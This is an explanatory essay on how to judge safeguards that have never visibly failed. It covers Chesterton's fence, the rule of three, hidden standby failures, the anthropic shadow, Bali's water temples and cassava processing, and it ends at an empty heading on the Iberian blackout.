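# Detecting load-bearing safeguards that have never visibly failed

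## Why a safeguard that has never failed is hard to judge

A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of a harm, whether or not anyone designed it to. Many safeguards are easy to value because people see them working. Others work unnoticed, so nobody knows how valuable they are until they are gone.

India's vultures were a quiet safeguard. They ate dead livestock that would otherwise have rotted in the open. In the 1990s their numbers fell by as much as 95 to 99 percent. The likely cause, according to Stanford Health Policy's *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, was diclofenac, a common painkiller present in the carcasses of treated livestock. No one put a figure on the vultures' benefit until after the decline, when Frank and Sudarshan's 2024 paper of the same title estimated that their loss raised human mortality by more than 4 percent.

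Suppose a warehouse has had a night watchman for ten years and has never had a theft. He may have deterred many thieves, he may have slept through every shift while no thief came, or the warehouse may hold nothing worth stealing. In each case, the owner sees the same clean record, meaning a period with no visible failure of the safeguard and no visible harm of the kind it guards against.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these cases can be. Call an occasion on which a safeguard is actually needed a demand. Let *d* be the number of demands a year, *s* the share of them that the safeguard stops, and *u* the share in which nothing else would have stopped the harm. If these are independent, then:

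- visible harms per year = *d* × (1 − *s*) × *u*
- harms the safeguard prevents per year = *d* × *s* × *u*

Suppose *u* = 1, so that the watchman is the only protection. A good watchman who faces ten attempted thefts a year and stops 99 percent of them prevents 9.9 thefts a year and lets through one every ten years, on average. A watchman who is always asleep, in a district with an average of one attempted theft every ten years, prevents none and also lets through one every ten years, on average. The owner has the same chance of ten years without a theft in either case, and cannot tell from the thefts alone whether the watchman is good or asleep.

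### Kinds of safeguard

Five terms cover most of the cases.

| Kind | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing | Removing it would raise expected harm substantially, given everything else in place | The chlorine in a town's drinking water |
| Idle | Removing it would change nothing, because the hazard is absent or the safeguard does not work | A fire extinguisher that lost its pressure years ago |
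| Standby | It acts only when a rare event calls on it | The spare tyre in a car |
| Masked | Its loss would go unnoticed for now, because another safeguard covers for it | The handbrake of a car that its driver always parks in gear |
| By-product | It is a protective effect of something that exists for another purpose | A pet dog whose barking puts burglars off |

The terms overlap. The vultures were both a by-product safeguard and a load-bearing one, and a dam's emergency spillway may be both standby and load-bearing.

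When a load-bearing safeguard that meets demands every day breaks, the failure rarely stays hidden for long. If a chlorine pump stops, people may soon fall ill, and somebody will check the pump. Standby safeguards are much harder to judge, because one that works looks the same as one that has failed until it is needed. A driver who has had no puncture in ten years has learnt something about the roads, but still doesn't know whether the spare tyre is flat.

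A masked safeguard does face demands, in this case every time the car is parked on a hill, but the gearbox would hold the car anyway (*u* is close to zero). The handbrake may bear no load until somebody borrows the car and leaves it in neutral.

By-product safeguards have a different problem, because nobody keeps a record for them. A household doesn't list its pet dog as a security measure, for example, so no one weighs the burglaries it prevents against the cost of feeding it. The worst cases combine several of these features. A clerk who processes orders but would refuse an unlawful one is both a by-product safeguard and a standby one. The clerk's job description doesn't mention refusing, and the clerk may never need to do it in a whole career. If the office replaces the clerk with software, it loses this safeguard too, quite possibly without anyone having known it was there.

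### Chesterton's fence

The best-known advice about removing things one does not understand comes from G. K. Chesterton's essay "The Drift from Domesticity", in *The Thing* (1929). Two reformers come upon a fence across a road. One sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. The other refuses, but says he may let him destroy it once he can explain what it is for.

Chesterton used the fence to illustrate his defense of the family household. He argued that fences do not grow by themselves and sleepwalkers do not build them: "Some person had some reason for thinking it would be a good thing". He required reformers to investigate a fence's purposes before removing it, which is a sensible enough default. They may find that those purposes were bad from the start, have become bad, or have lapsed, in which case the fence need not stay.

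Chesterton's condition has two serious weaknesses, though. One is that it assumes the reason for building a thing is the reason to keep it. In *Accidentally Load Bearing* (2023), Jeff Kaufman describes rebuilding a bathroom in which a vertical stud was in the way. He could easily tell that it had been part of a closet partition, and he no longer needed it for that, so by Chesterton's condition he could remove it. But other, badly thought-out changes to the house had shifted weight onto the stud, which was now helping to hold up the second floor. Kaufman has often run into the same problem in complex computer systems, where he recommends reading the change history and the original design documents, and then also looking closely at how the component fits into the system today.

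Chesterton's argument starts from the fact that someone built the fence. Some safeguards, such as the vultures, arose naturally, so they have no builder whose reasons we could investigate.

The rule's other weakness is that, taken strictly, it protects many useless practices. Burget, in *Chesterton’s Fence vs The Onion in the Varnish* (2022), compares the fence with a story from *The Periodic Table*, by the chemist and writer Primo Levi. A varnish recipe called for slices of onion in the boiling linseed oil but gave no reason. An old varnish maker told Levi that workers used to test the oil's heat by seeing whether a slice of onion fried in it, and that the onion had stayed in the recipe after thermometers replaced the test.

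The same chapter, which a reader quotes at length in reply to Burget, contains a better example. Just after the Second World War, Levi worked out how to rescue a stock of anti-rust paint that had spoiled because its chromate was too alkaline. He used ammonium chloride to neutralise it. The factory added the salt to the formula as a preventive while it used up the bad chromate, which later disappeared from the market. Years afterwards a chemist named Bruni asked why the salt was in a paint that the factory made at twenty or thirty tons a month. The veterans told him that it had always been there, that nobody knew its use, and that he should be careful about taking it out because "one never knows". In Levi's judgment it was by then useless and probably a bit harmful, since ammonium chloride tends to corrode iron. The safeguard had stopped being useful once the bad chromate was gone, but no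 one at the factory could tell.

The veterans followed only half of Chesterton's rule. They refused to remove what they could not explain, but no one looked for the explanation. Looking might not have helped, because Levi's original report was long gone. When the reason can't be recovered, following the rule strictly means leaving the salt in the paint forever.

Burget thinks the fence and the onion teach the same lesson, to understand before acting. Three of his readers object. One, who writes as gwern, takes Levi's chapter as a case against the fence, because such leftovers waste material and get in the way of improvements. He argues that if nobody can find the reason for a practice, one should drop it and learn from what happens. Another points out that a chemist can leave out the onion and check whether the varnish is any worse, without knowing why the onion was first added. A third observes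 that there are far more unexplained practices than there is time to investigate them.

The suggested testing works well for varnish, because a bad batch is easy to notice, but much less well for a standby safeguard. If a driver takes out the spare tyre for a month and has no puncture, the trial succeeds but teaches the driver nothing about whether the spare is needed.

### The preparedness paradox

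A clean record can also make people doubt the danger itself. When prevention succeeds, people see no harm and may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and the effort wasted. This is called the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the Y2K computer bug, which people still argue about.

*Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of Israel's 2013 polio campaign, describes a "paradox of success", in which eradicating a disease makes the public feel less threatened by it and makes further campaigns seem less important. A public health physician who compared successful eradication to "shooting yourself in the leg" told the researchers that it would have been much easier to get people vaccinated after a case of polio than before one.

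The preparedness paradox differs from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's similarly named prevention paradox. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains Rose's idea that a measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. That would be true even if everyone could fully see the benefits, whereas the preparedness paradox arises because people can't.

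In 2013 the US Supreme Court split over a safeguard whose success could make it look unnecessary. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain places with a history of racial discrimination in voting to get federal permission, known as preclearance, before changing their voting procedures. The majority struck down the provision that decided which places were covered because, according to the National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder*, current needs must justify such requirements. Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) objected that, in the Court's view, the law's "very success" demanded its dormancy. She wrote that dropping preclearance while it was still working was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

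Ginsburg's umbrella comparison assumes that it is raining, but a clean record doesn't show whether it is. She had evidence on this point. Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting* reports that the Justice Department dealt with more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in the covered places over 22 years, or more than one a week. Preclearance left a record of the problems it had handled, but vultures, watchmen and law-abiding clerks mostly leave none.

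It is less clear whether the paradox makes voters turn against prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in 3,141 American counties and county equivalents, for elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. On average they showed no response to spending on preparedness, although the paper estimates that each dollar of it avoids about $15 in damage. One explanation the paper suggests is that citizens cannot observe how bad the disaster would have been without the spending. Another is that relief reaches people mostly as direct payments, which they may prefer to public works.

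More recently, however, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Short, Gilens and Mendelberg, 2026) found majority support for prevention in surveys. The support held up across different wordings and against counter-arguments, and respondents were willing to give up some disaster relief or pay higher taxes for prevention. Election results suggested that people vote accordingly, and the support crossed party lines, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Politicians may lag behind voters, as the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators are still more willing to pay for relief than for prevention.

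So the claim that the public does not care about prevention looks weak. But even voters who strongly want prevention can have no way of telling which measures prevented anything.

### Two errors

Someone deciding whether to keep a safeguard with a clean record can err by removing one that is load-bearing or by keeping one that is not. In *Shelby County*, the majority worried about keeping an unnecessary safeguard, while Ginsburg worried about removing a necessary one.

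Wrongly keeping a safeguard does steady, often visible harm. In another of Levi's stories, a factory burned off 16 percent of a synthetic resin until 1953 to make it soluble in oil. The resin was already soluble, but the older one it replaced had needed the treatment. Some harm is less visible, since a varnish maker who trusts the onion has less reason to look for a thermometer. And if a safeguard is idle because it is broken, people who keep it may rely on it. An empty fire extinguisher can be worse than a bare hook, because people who see the bare hook know to buy an extinguisher.

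Wrongly removing a safeguard tends to do no harm at first and a great deal later. The essay *Load Bearing Walls* points out that the roof may come down years after the wall went, when it is too late to put the wall back. Even where rebuilding is possible, it may be much harder than demolition. In a discussion of Jason Crawford's short piece *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, one reader gives the example of close-knit communities. A person can leave one by renting a flat in another city, but founding one means coordinating many people. Crawford himself, however, argues that somebody took the old fence down for a reason, and that a reformer who wants it back should first learn what trouble it caused.

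Suppose a safeguard's removal could be undone at no cost. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguard is load-bearing, *L* the expected yearly harm from removing it if it is, and *C* the yearly cost of keeping it. The safeguard is then worth keeping if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, an inspection that costs $20,000 a year and might be preventing $2 million a year in harm is worth keeping if *p* is above 1 percent. When removal is hard to reverse, the threshold for *p* should be even lower.

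This usually favours caution for a single cheap rule, but organisations have hundreds of rules. Five hundred such inspections cost $10 million a year. If 1 percent of them are load-bearing, the set just about pays for itself. If the true share is 0.2 percent, the organisation is spending $10 million to prevent $2 million of harm, and still cannot cut the list safely because it does not know which inspection matters. Nobody can tell 1 percent from 0.2 percent by instinct, and the argument that "one never knows" applies equally to both.

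Several kinds of methods can produce better estimates. Statisticians can calculate how much confidence a clean record of a given length justifies. Analysts can trace what each part of a system does now, regardless of what its builders intended. Engineers can remove the safeguard from a model and recompute the risk, or remove the real safeguard on a small scale and observe what happens. When an accident or a change in the law removes a safeguard in some places but not others, researchers can compare them. Historians can reconstruct what would probably have happened without the safeguard, and investigators of accidents and near misses can find out which protections held and which were already gone.

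## What a clean record can and cannot prove

People usually state a clean record in years, but the number of times the safeguard has been needed matters more. If a dam's emergency spillway has gone forty years without failing, but the reservoir has never risen high enough to reach it, those years are no evidence that the spillway works. A circuit breaker that cut the power correctly fifty times in one stormy winter has a much better record, even though that record covers only a few months.

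### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard has met *n* demands without failing. If the demands are independent and the safeguard fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance shrinks quickly as *p* grows, so a long run of successes makes a large *p* hard to believe. Statisticians often take 5 percent as the cut-off and look for the *p* at which a clean record would be only that likely:

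- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

This upper bound of 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence, is called the rule of three. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3 percent. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995) to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

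It takes about 300 demands without a failure to support a claim that a safeguard fails at most 1 percent of the time. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, which uses a closely related calculation, puts the requirement at 297 runs if none fails and 472 if one does. A standby safeguard that is needed once a decade would take 3,000 years to accumulate 300 demands.

Even a fairly long test can pass many safeguards that should fail. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested each robot skill in 100 trials and failed any skill that had even one safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of passing that test. One attempt at a phone-placing skill passed with no aborts, while another failed with only one. After running 300 more trials for each of four borderline skills, the researchers concluded that the phone-placing failure had probably been bad luck.

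The rule also assumes that the demands are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred fire drills on sunny weekday mornings reveal little about a fire at night. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar bounds for AI agents and warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over from one setting to another.

3/*n* is an upper bound on the probability of failure, so it makes a poor estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the overestimate grows when people combine several probabilities. Suppose a plant shuts down safely only if ten valves all close, and it has done so 300 times without a failure. The rule gives each valve a bound of 1 percent, and adding the ten bounds suggests that a shutdown could fail 10 percent of the time. But the plant as a whole has the same record as each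 valve, so its bound is also 1 percent.

For most quiet safeguards, nobody counts demands. People count harms, and the rule of three works for those too. After *T* years without a harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate of harm is about 3/*T*, so forty years give a bound of 7.5 percent a year. But this is a bound on the rate with the safeguard in place, *d* × (1 − *s*) × *u* in the notation used for the night watchman. Someone thinking of removing the safeguard needs to know the harm it prevents, *d* × *s* × *u*, which the rule does not bound.

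### Weighing the explanations

A better way to use a record of harms is to ask how likely that record would be under each possible explanation. For example, a non-return valve keeps dirty water from flowing back into a building's supply when the mains pressure drops. Suppose a drop large enough to cause backflow has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, nothing else protects the building, and nobody can see the valve working. The building has had clean water for forty years.

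Forty clean years are certain if the valve works, and have a probability of 0.98⁴⁰, or 45 percent, if it has been broken all along. The record therefore favours a working valve over a broken one by only about 2.2 to 1. Seeing a coin land heads once is nearly as good evidence (2 to 1) that it has two heads rather than being fair. A ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 148 clean years.

The mains pressure may also never drop that far, in which case forty clean years are certain whatever state the valve is in. If someone starts by thinking the three explanations are equally likely, the record changes the probabilities as follows.

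| Explanation | Chance of forty clean years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard, working valve | 100% | 33% | 41% |
| Real hazard, broken valve | 45% | 33% | 18% |
| No hazard | 100% | 33% | 41% |

The valve is load-bearing only in the first row, and forty years without a failure have raised the probability of that row by eight percentage points. More such years would gradually rule out the broken-valve case, but they would never show whether the valve is working or the hazard is absent. To learn that, the owner needs other data, such as the water company's pressure logs or reports of near misses in similar buildings.

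Telling a good safeguard from a somewhat better one takes a lot more evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much for tests in which an AI system produces no harmful output. It takes 138 clean trials to favour a harm rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent by two to one, and 458 to favour it by ten to one.

The record contains so little information that conclusions depend heavily on the starting probabilities. An owner who began 80 percent sure that there was no hazard, and divided the rest equally, would finish with a probability of 11 percent for the working valve instead of 41. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that conclusions from zero failures are "seriously sensitive" to such assumptions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that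 deliberately pessimistic figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends putting in everything one knows. Sometimes the difference in probabilities doesn't change the decision. If the valve had the costs and benefits of the $20,000 inspection described earlier, which was worth keeping at any probability above 1 percent, both owners would keep it.

### Failures that nobody notices

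In the valve example, the valve either worked for all forty years or for none of them. Many standby safeguards start out working and break while nobody is using them, as batteries run down, hinges rust and staff forget a procedure. Suppose a safeguard breaks at a constant rate of λ a year, and the failure stays hidden until someone tests the safeguard. The probability that it is broken *t* years after its last successful test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If τ is the number of years between tests, averaging over that interval gives:

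- average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ) ≈ λτ/2

The approximation holds when λτ is small. The probability then rises almost linearly from zero to λτ, so its average is about half of λτ.

A safeguard that has stood unused for twenty years deserves less trust than it did when new, even with a clean record. At a failure rate of 0.02 a year, its average unavailability is about 1 percent if it is tested yearly. Without any tests, its unavailability averages about 18 percent over the twenty years and reaches 33 percent at the end.

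The formula assumes that each test finds every failure and that repairs are immediate. Suppose a hospital starts its emergency generator every year but never connects the building to it, and that one failure in ten would show up only under load. Those failures build up at 0.002 a year. After twenty years of perfect test certificates, there is a 4 percent chance that such a failure has disabled the generator, while the failures that the yearly test catches contribute only about 1 percent on average.

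### Very high reliability

Some safeguards have to be so reliable that nobody could run enough tests to prove they are. The best-known requirement in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. This is less excessive than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

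Suppose an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate is constant but unknown, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a program with 1,000 clean hours has an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failing for 10⁹ hours, which is about 114,000 years.

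An observer who starts with strong beliefs can reach the target sooner, but the conclusion then comes almost entirely from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins.

A development method's past successes give only limited assurance about its next product. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, *n* successes in *n* earlier projects give the next project a success probability of only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Running many identical copies of a product provides much stronger evidence, because their operating hours add up. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit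 of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Computers have since become much faster, so testers can simulate far more demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but found that it shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the program that checks the outputs can be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take three billion demands without a failure.

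The pair held that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. Other writers often credited them with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they replied that they had not. They also disagreed with engineers who want to drop the probabilities altogether, because they consider it useful to know when a calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service.

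### The catcher and the wall

Even a full count of demands can mislead when a second safeguard stands behind the first. Philosophers call this problem preemptive prevention. In an example that Michael McDermott published in 1995, he catches a cricket ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Nearly everyone he asked said at first that the catch had not prevented the ball from hitting the window, because the wall would have stopped it anyway. McDermott then argued that he and the wall had together protected the window, and asked which of the two had done it. Nearly everyone now credited the catch, since the wall had contributed nothing.

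*Casting a Shadow on Lewis's Theory of Causation* (Sayan 2019) quotes this exchange and sides with the first answer, arguing that the window was never in any real danger. John Collins agreed about the wall in 2000, but said that the first fielder's catch does save the window if the backup is a second fielder with a hand already out for the ball. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) adds a version in which the window is on the moon and gravity is the backup, which makes people even less inclined to credit the catch. Collins and the philosopher David Lewis concluded that such judgments depend on how far-fetched it would be for the backup to fail. Hitchcock doubts there is a single right answer, because everyone already agrees about what would have happened in each case.

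Someone deciding whether to keep a safeguard needs to know whether the outcome depends on it, not whether it deserves credit for the outcome. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007), one event counterfactually depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Suppose a catcher stops balls in front of a wall that shields a window. If the wall is certain to hold, the window's survival does not depend on the catcher, who could catch thousands of balls without a miss and still give the window no extra protection.

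But real walls have gaps. Suppose 1,000 balls a year fly towards the window, the catcher misses one in ten, the wall lets through one in a hundred, and the two fail independently.

| In place | Broken windows a year |
|---|---|
| Catcher and wall | 1 |
| Wall only | 10 |
| Catcher only | 100 |
| Neither | 1,000 |

Removing the catcher would lead to 9 more broken windows a year, removing the wall to 99 more, and removing both to 999 more. Engineers call the risk without a component divided by the present risk its risk achievement worth, which is 10 for the catcher and 100 for the wall. One manager could dismiss the catcher because the wall is there, while another knocks down the wall because the catcher rarely misses. Each decision might look reasonable on its own. Anyone assessing a masked safeguard therefore has to ask whether its backup works today and whether it will stay in place.

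The backup may also fail on the same occasions as the first safeguard. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could work where another failed. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. In the same way, if the ten balls a year that get past the wall are all too high for the catcher, ten windows break with or without the catcher. The catcher's own success rate is still 90 percent.

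### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

Clean records can also mislead because some of those with bad records no longer exist. Suppose 1,000 firms rely on the same useless safeguard against a hazard that has a 2 percent chance of striking each firm each year and always bankrupts the firms it strikes. After forty years, about 446 firms remain, and none of them has ever had a failure. A researcher who studies only these firms will find a perfect record, however bad the safeguard is, and will miss the roughly 554 bankruptcies that they would have found by tracking all 1,000 firms from the start.

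Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates survivorship bias with ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that shows little about the diet if someone chose them because they had lived to 100. If someone had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

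Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, argued that a similar bias affects estimates of risks to humanity. No one can find a catastrophe in Earth's past that would have left no one to look for it, so they concluded that the historical record leads people to underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. They thought historical estimates deserve no confidence for events certain to cause human extinction.

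In their main numerical example, a supervolcano erupts with probability 0.5 in each period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability 0.1. Each period therefore has a 0.5 probability of no eruption and a 0.05 probability of an eruption that humanity survives. Among the periods that humanity survives, 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, have an eruption. Survivors who look back will tend to find about one eruption every eleven periods, although the true probability is 5.5 times as high.

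Thomas accepts that calculation but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. They have another piece of evidence, which is that they survived. Suppose they have lived through eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and compare a true probability of one half with one of one in eleven:

- Surviving eleven periods has a probability of about 0.14 percent if the true figure is one half, and 39 percent if it is one in eleven. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1.
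- Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of 39 percent if the true figure is one half, and 10 percent if it is one in eleven. This favours the higher figure by about 4 to 1.

Together, the two pieces of evidence favour one in eleven by about 72 to 1, so the frequency the survivors observe is a sensible estimate. On this view, the shadow argument takes account of the 4 to 1 but leaves out the 280 to 1.

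Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that survivors could only have observed survival. Bostrom has compared this kind of bias to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many are in the pond. Thomas answers that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. A Martian watching Earth through the same eleven periods could have seen humanity die out, and would take humanity's survival as a sign that eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts about Earth should agree.

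One step in Thomas's argument is open to dispute because some theories treat a person's own existence as evidence about how many people there are. Extinctions change that number, so these theories can give different odds. Thomas prefers to keep ordinary reasoning about chances free of such questions, but expects other philosophers to object. Thomas was not the first critic; the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page lists a June 2022 post called "Against Anthropic Shadow".

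Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and infers that a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue, so that unexpectedly small human actions could set it off. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival so far gives no reason to expect that kind of hidden fragility. Survival is then ordinary evidence that natural extinction events are rare, and the rule of three applies to it as to any other clean record.

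## Finding protective functions that nobody designed

A reviewer can't apply the rule of three, or any other test, to a safeguard that nobody has listed. To find by-product safeguards, the reviewer has to start from whatever is about to be removed and work out everything it does.

Suppose a village post office is closing and parcel lockers will replace it. Functional tracing, as this kind of search is called here, takes three steps:

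1. **Record everything the post office does besides its stated purpose.** Its clerk officially hands over parcels and pensions. A reviewer who spends a week behind the counter may see the clerk talk a customer out of sending money to a swindler, or phone a regular who has not turned up.
2. **Trace who relies on each effect.** Asking people is not enough, because the regular's daughter may rely on that phone call without knowing that anyone makes it. The reviewer can also look at what went wrong in weeks when the clerk was ill.
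3. **Ask which effects the replacement will not reproduce.** The lockers hand over parcels at any hour, but they will not stop the swindler or miss the regular.

These steps require somebody to watch the post office closely, but not to know why it opened, as Chesterton's rule about the fence would. Planners in Bali failed to watch a much older institution closely.

### Bali's water temples

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraces irrigated from shared rivers. Farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak, which has its own temple. Larger regional temples bring several subaks together. According to *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, farmers used to plant by a calendar set by the subaks and the temple at the island's crater lake.

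By the 1970s the Indonesian government wanted the country to grow more of its own rice, so it had farmers plant new high-yielding varieties continuously, with new fertilisers and pesticides. Harvests rose sharply but soon plummeted as water ran short and pests and diseases broke out on an unprecedented scale. Priests and farmers argued that the rice needed the temple system. Planners dismissed this because they thought the temples were purely religious and the farmers were resisting modernity.

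The anthropologist Stephen Lansing went to Bali in 1983 to study what the temples did. He followed a subak leader through the rituals and the farm work, then visited other subaks and temples. Besides holding rituals, the temples were where farmers met to agree on when each subak would plant and irrigate. The rituals did not always match the work in the fields, so the religious calendar alone did not explain much.

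Galesic's *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* describes the trade-off those agreements dealt with. If all the farmers plant at once, there may not be enough water, especially for those far downstream, but if they stagger their planting, pests can move from field to field and always find food. Neighbours who leave their fields fallow at the same time starve the pests, which also gives upstream farmers, who could otherwise take all the water they liked, a reason to cooperate with those downstream.

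To find out how much the coordination mattered, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model, which they published in 1993. It worked roughly as follows:

1. They mapped 172 subaks along two rivers, the Oos and the Petanu, together with their dams and temples.
2. For each of 12 catchment basins, they worked out how much of the rainfall reached the streams.
3. They gave each subak a cropping pattern, meaning a schedule of what it would plant and when.
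4. Month by month, the program calculated river flow, demand for water, rice growth and the number of pests. The pests multiplied where they had rice to eat and spread to nearby subaks.
5. The program then calculated each subak's harvest.

As a check, they entered real rainfall and cropping patterns and compared the predicted harvests with the actual ones. They then held the environment constant and varied only how far the subaks coordinated.

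| Who plants together | Water | Pests |
|---|---|---|
| Each subak chooses at random | Demand is spread over the year | Pests nearly always find rice nearby |
| Clusters of subaks, as in the real temple groupings | Clusters take turns at peak demand | Pests starve during each cluster's fallow period |
| All 172 subaks | Everyone needs water at once | Pests starve during the common fallow period |

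The random arrangement, which resembles what happened during the Green Revolution, produced 4.9 tons of rice per hectare. Only coordination at the intermediate scale, which matched the traditional temple system, managed both pests and water, according to teaching notes from SESYNC, an American environmental research centre.

Lansing and Kremer also simulated how such a system could arise without a designer. They started the subaks on random patterns and let each one copy whichever neighbour had the best harvest. After some years, clusters like those of the temples appeared. Lansing told the Santa Fe Institute that it was almost impossible not to grow a water temple network in these simulations. That is probably too strong, since how well the simulated farmers organise themselves depends on how the pests behave and how the farmers make decisions. But the simulation shows that people can build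 a useful schedule by copying their neighbours, even if none of them understands the whole system.

Officials eventually acknowledged that ignoring the temples had done serious harm, according to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*. Andrew Vayda and Daniel Falvo were less convinced, pointing out that the new pesticides had also killed insects that eat rice pests, which would help to explain the outbreaks. Fieldwork in Java had also found that the wasps that attack one major pest were more common where farmers staggered their planting, so a shared fallow period may starve the pests' enemies as well as the pests.

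Lansing agreed about the pesticides, but reported surveys from the 1990s in which Balinese subaks that fallowed together had significantly fewer rice pests of every kind. He also objected that one of the studies cited against him used plots only ten metres square, whereas pest control on Bali requires fallow periods across whole subaks. Size also seems to matter in Java, where synchronised planting controlled pests effectively across areas of 10 to 100 hectares but poorly across thousands, apparently because the pests' natural enemies recovered too late. So coordinating too widely may be a mistake even where water is plentiful.

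The case that the calendar had a protective function is therefore good, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The government changed the rice, the chemicals and the calendar within a few years, so the failed harvests alone don't show how much damage each change did. The model also doesn't show that temples have to do the coordinating. An irrigation office that arranged the same clusters would get the same simulated harvests if farmers obeyed it. The planners erred by removing the calendar without providing another way to coordinate.

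### Cassava and customs without a purpose

Cassava, a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, contains compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process bitter cassava. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them.

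Most of this work looks unnecessary. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate symptoms, such as vomiting. A cook who skipped the rest would save hours and see no harm, because chronic poisoning can take years to appear. Farmers generally know that bitter cassava is dangerous, but they only need to copy the whole procedure, without knowing how much of the poison each step removes. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that cyanide poisoning is still a health problem there centuries later.

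The medical evidence comes largely from konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently weakens or paralyses both legs. It mostly strikes poor communities that live on bitter cassava, often when drought or war leaves people too hungry to process it properly. A 1981 outbreak in Mozambique affected more than 1,000 people. In the Bandundu region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, trade also contributed alongside hunger. A new road made it profitable to sell cassava in the capital, and families cut the soaking time from three days to one. Banea, Poulter and Rosling linked such shortcuts to cyanide exposure in a 1992 article.

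Researchers still dispute exactly how the poison damages the nerves, and comparing affected with unaffected villages cannot rule out other differences between them. Stronger evidence came from Banea and others, who taught women in affected villages to wet their cassava flour and let it stand, which releases much of the remaining cyanide. They reported that new cases stopped.

The body uses sulphur from protein to neutralise cyanide, so a family that eats enough meat or beans needs less soaking time. As with the handbrake and the gearbox, protein can mask the loss of the soaking. A reviewer who visited only well-fed villages might conclude that the three-day soak was a superstition.

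But cassava is a favourite example because the custom turned out to work, so it doesn't show that most customs do. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that traditional societies keep many practices that are useless or harmful. The Fore people of New Guinea, for instance, used to eat their dead relatives at funerals, which spread a fatal brain disease called kuru. Copying can preserve a harmful custom as easily as a helpful one, particularly when the harm takes years to appear. A custom's age is some evidence that it does not quickly destroy the people who follow it, but only weak evidence that it protects them.

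### Spinning generators and the Iberian blackout

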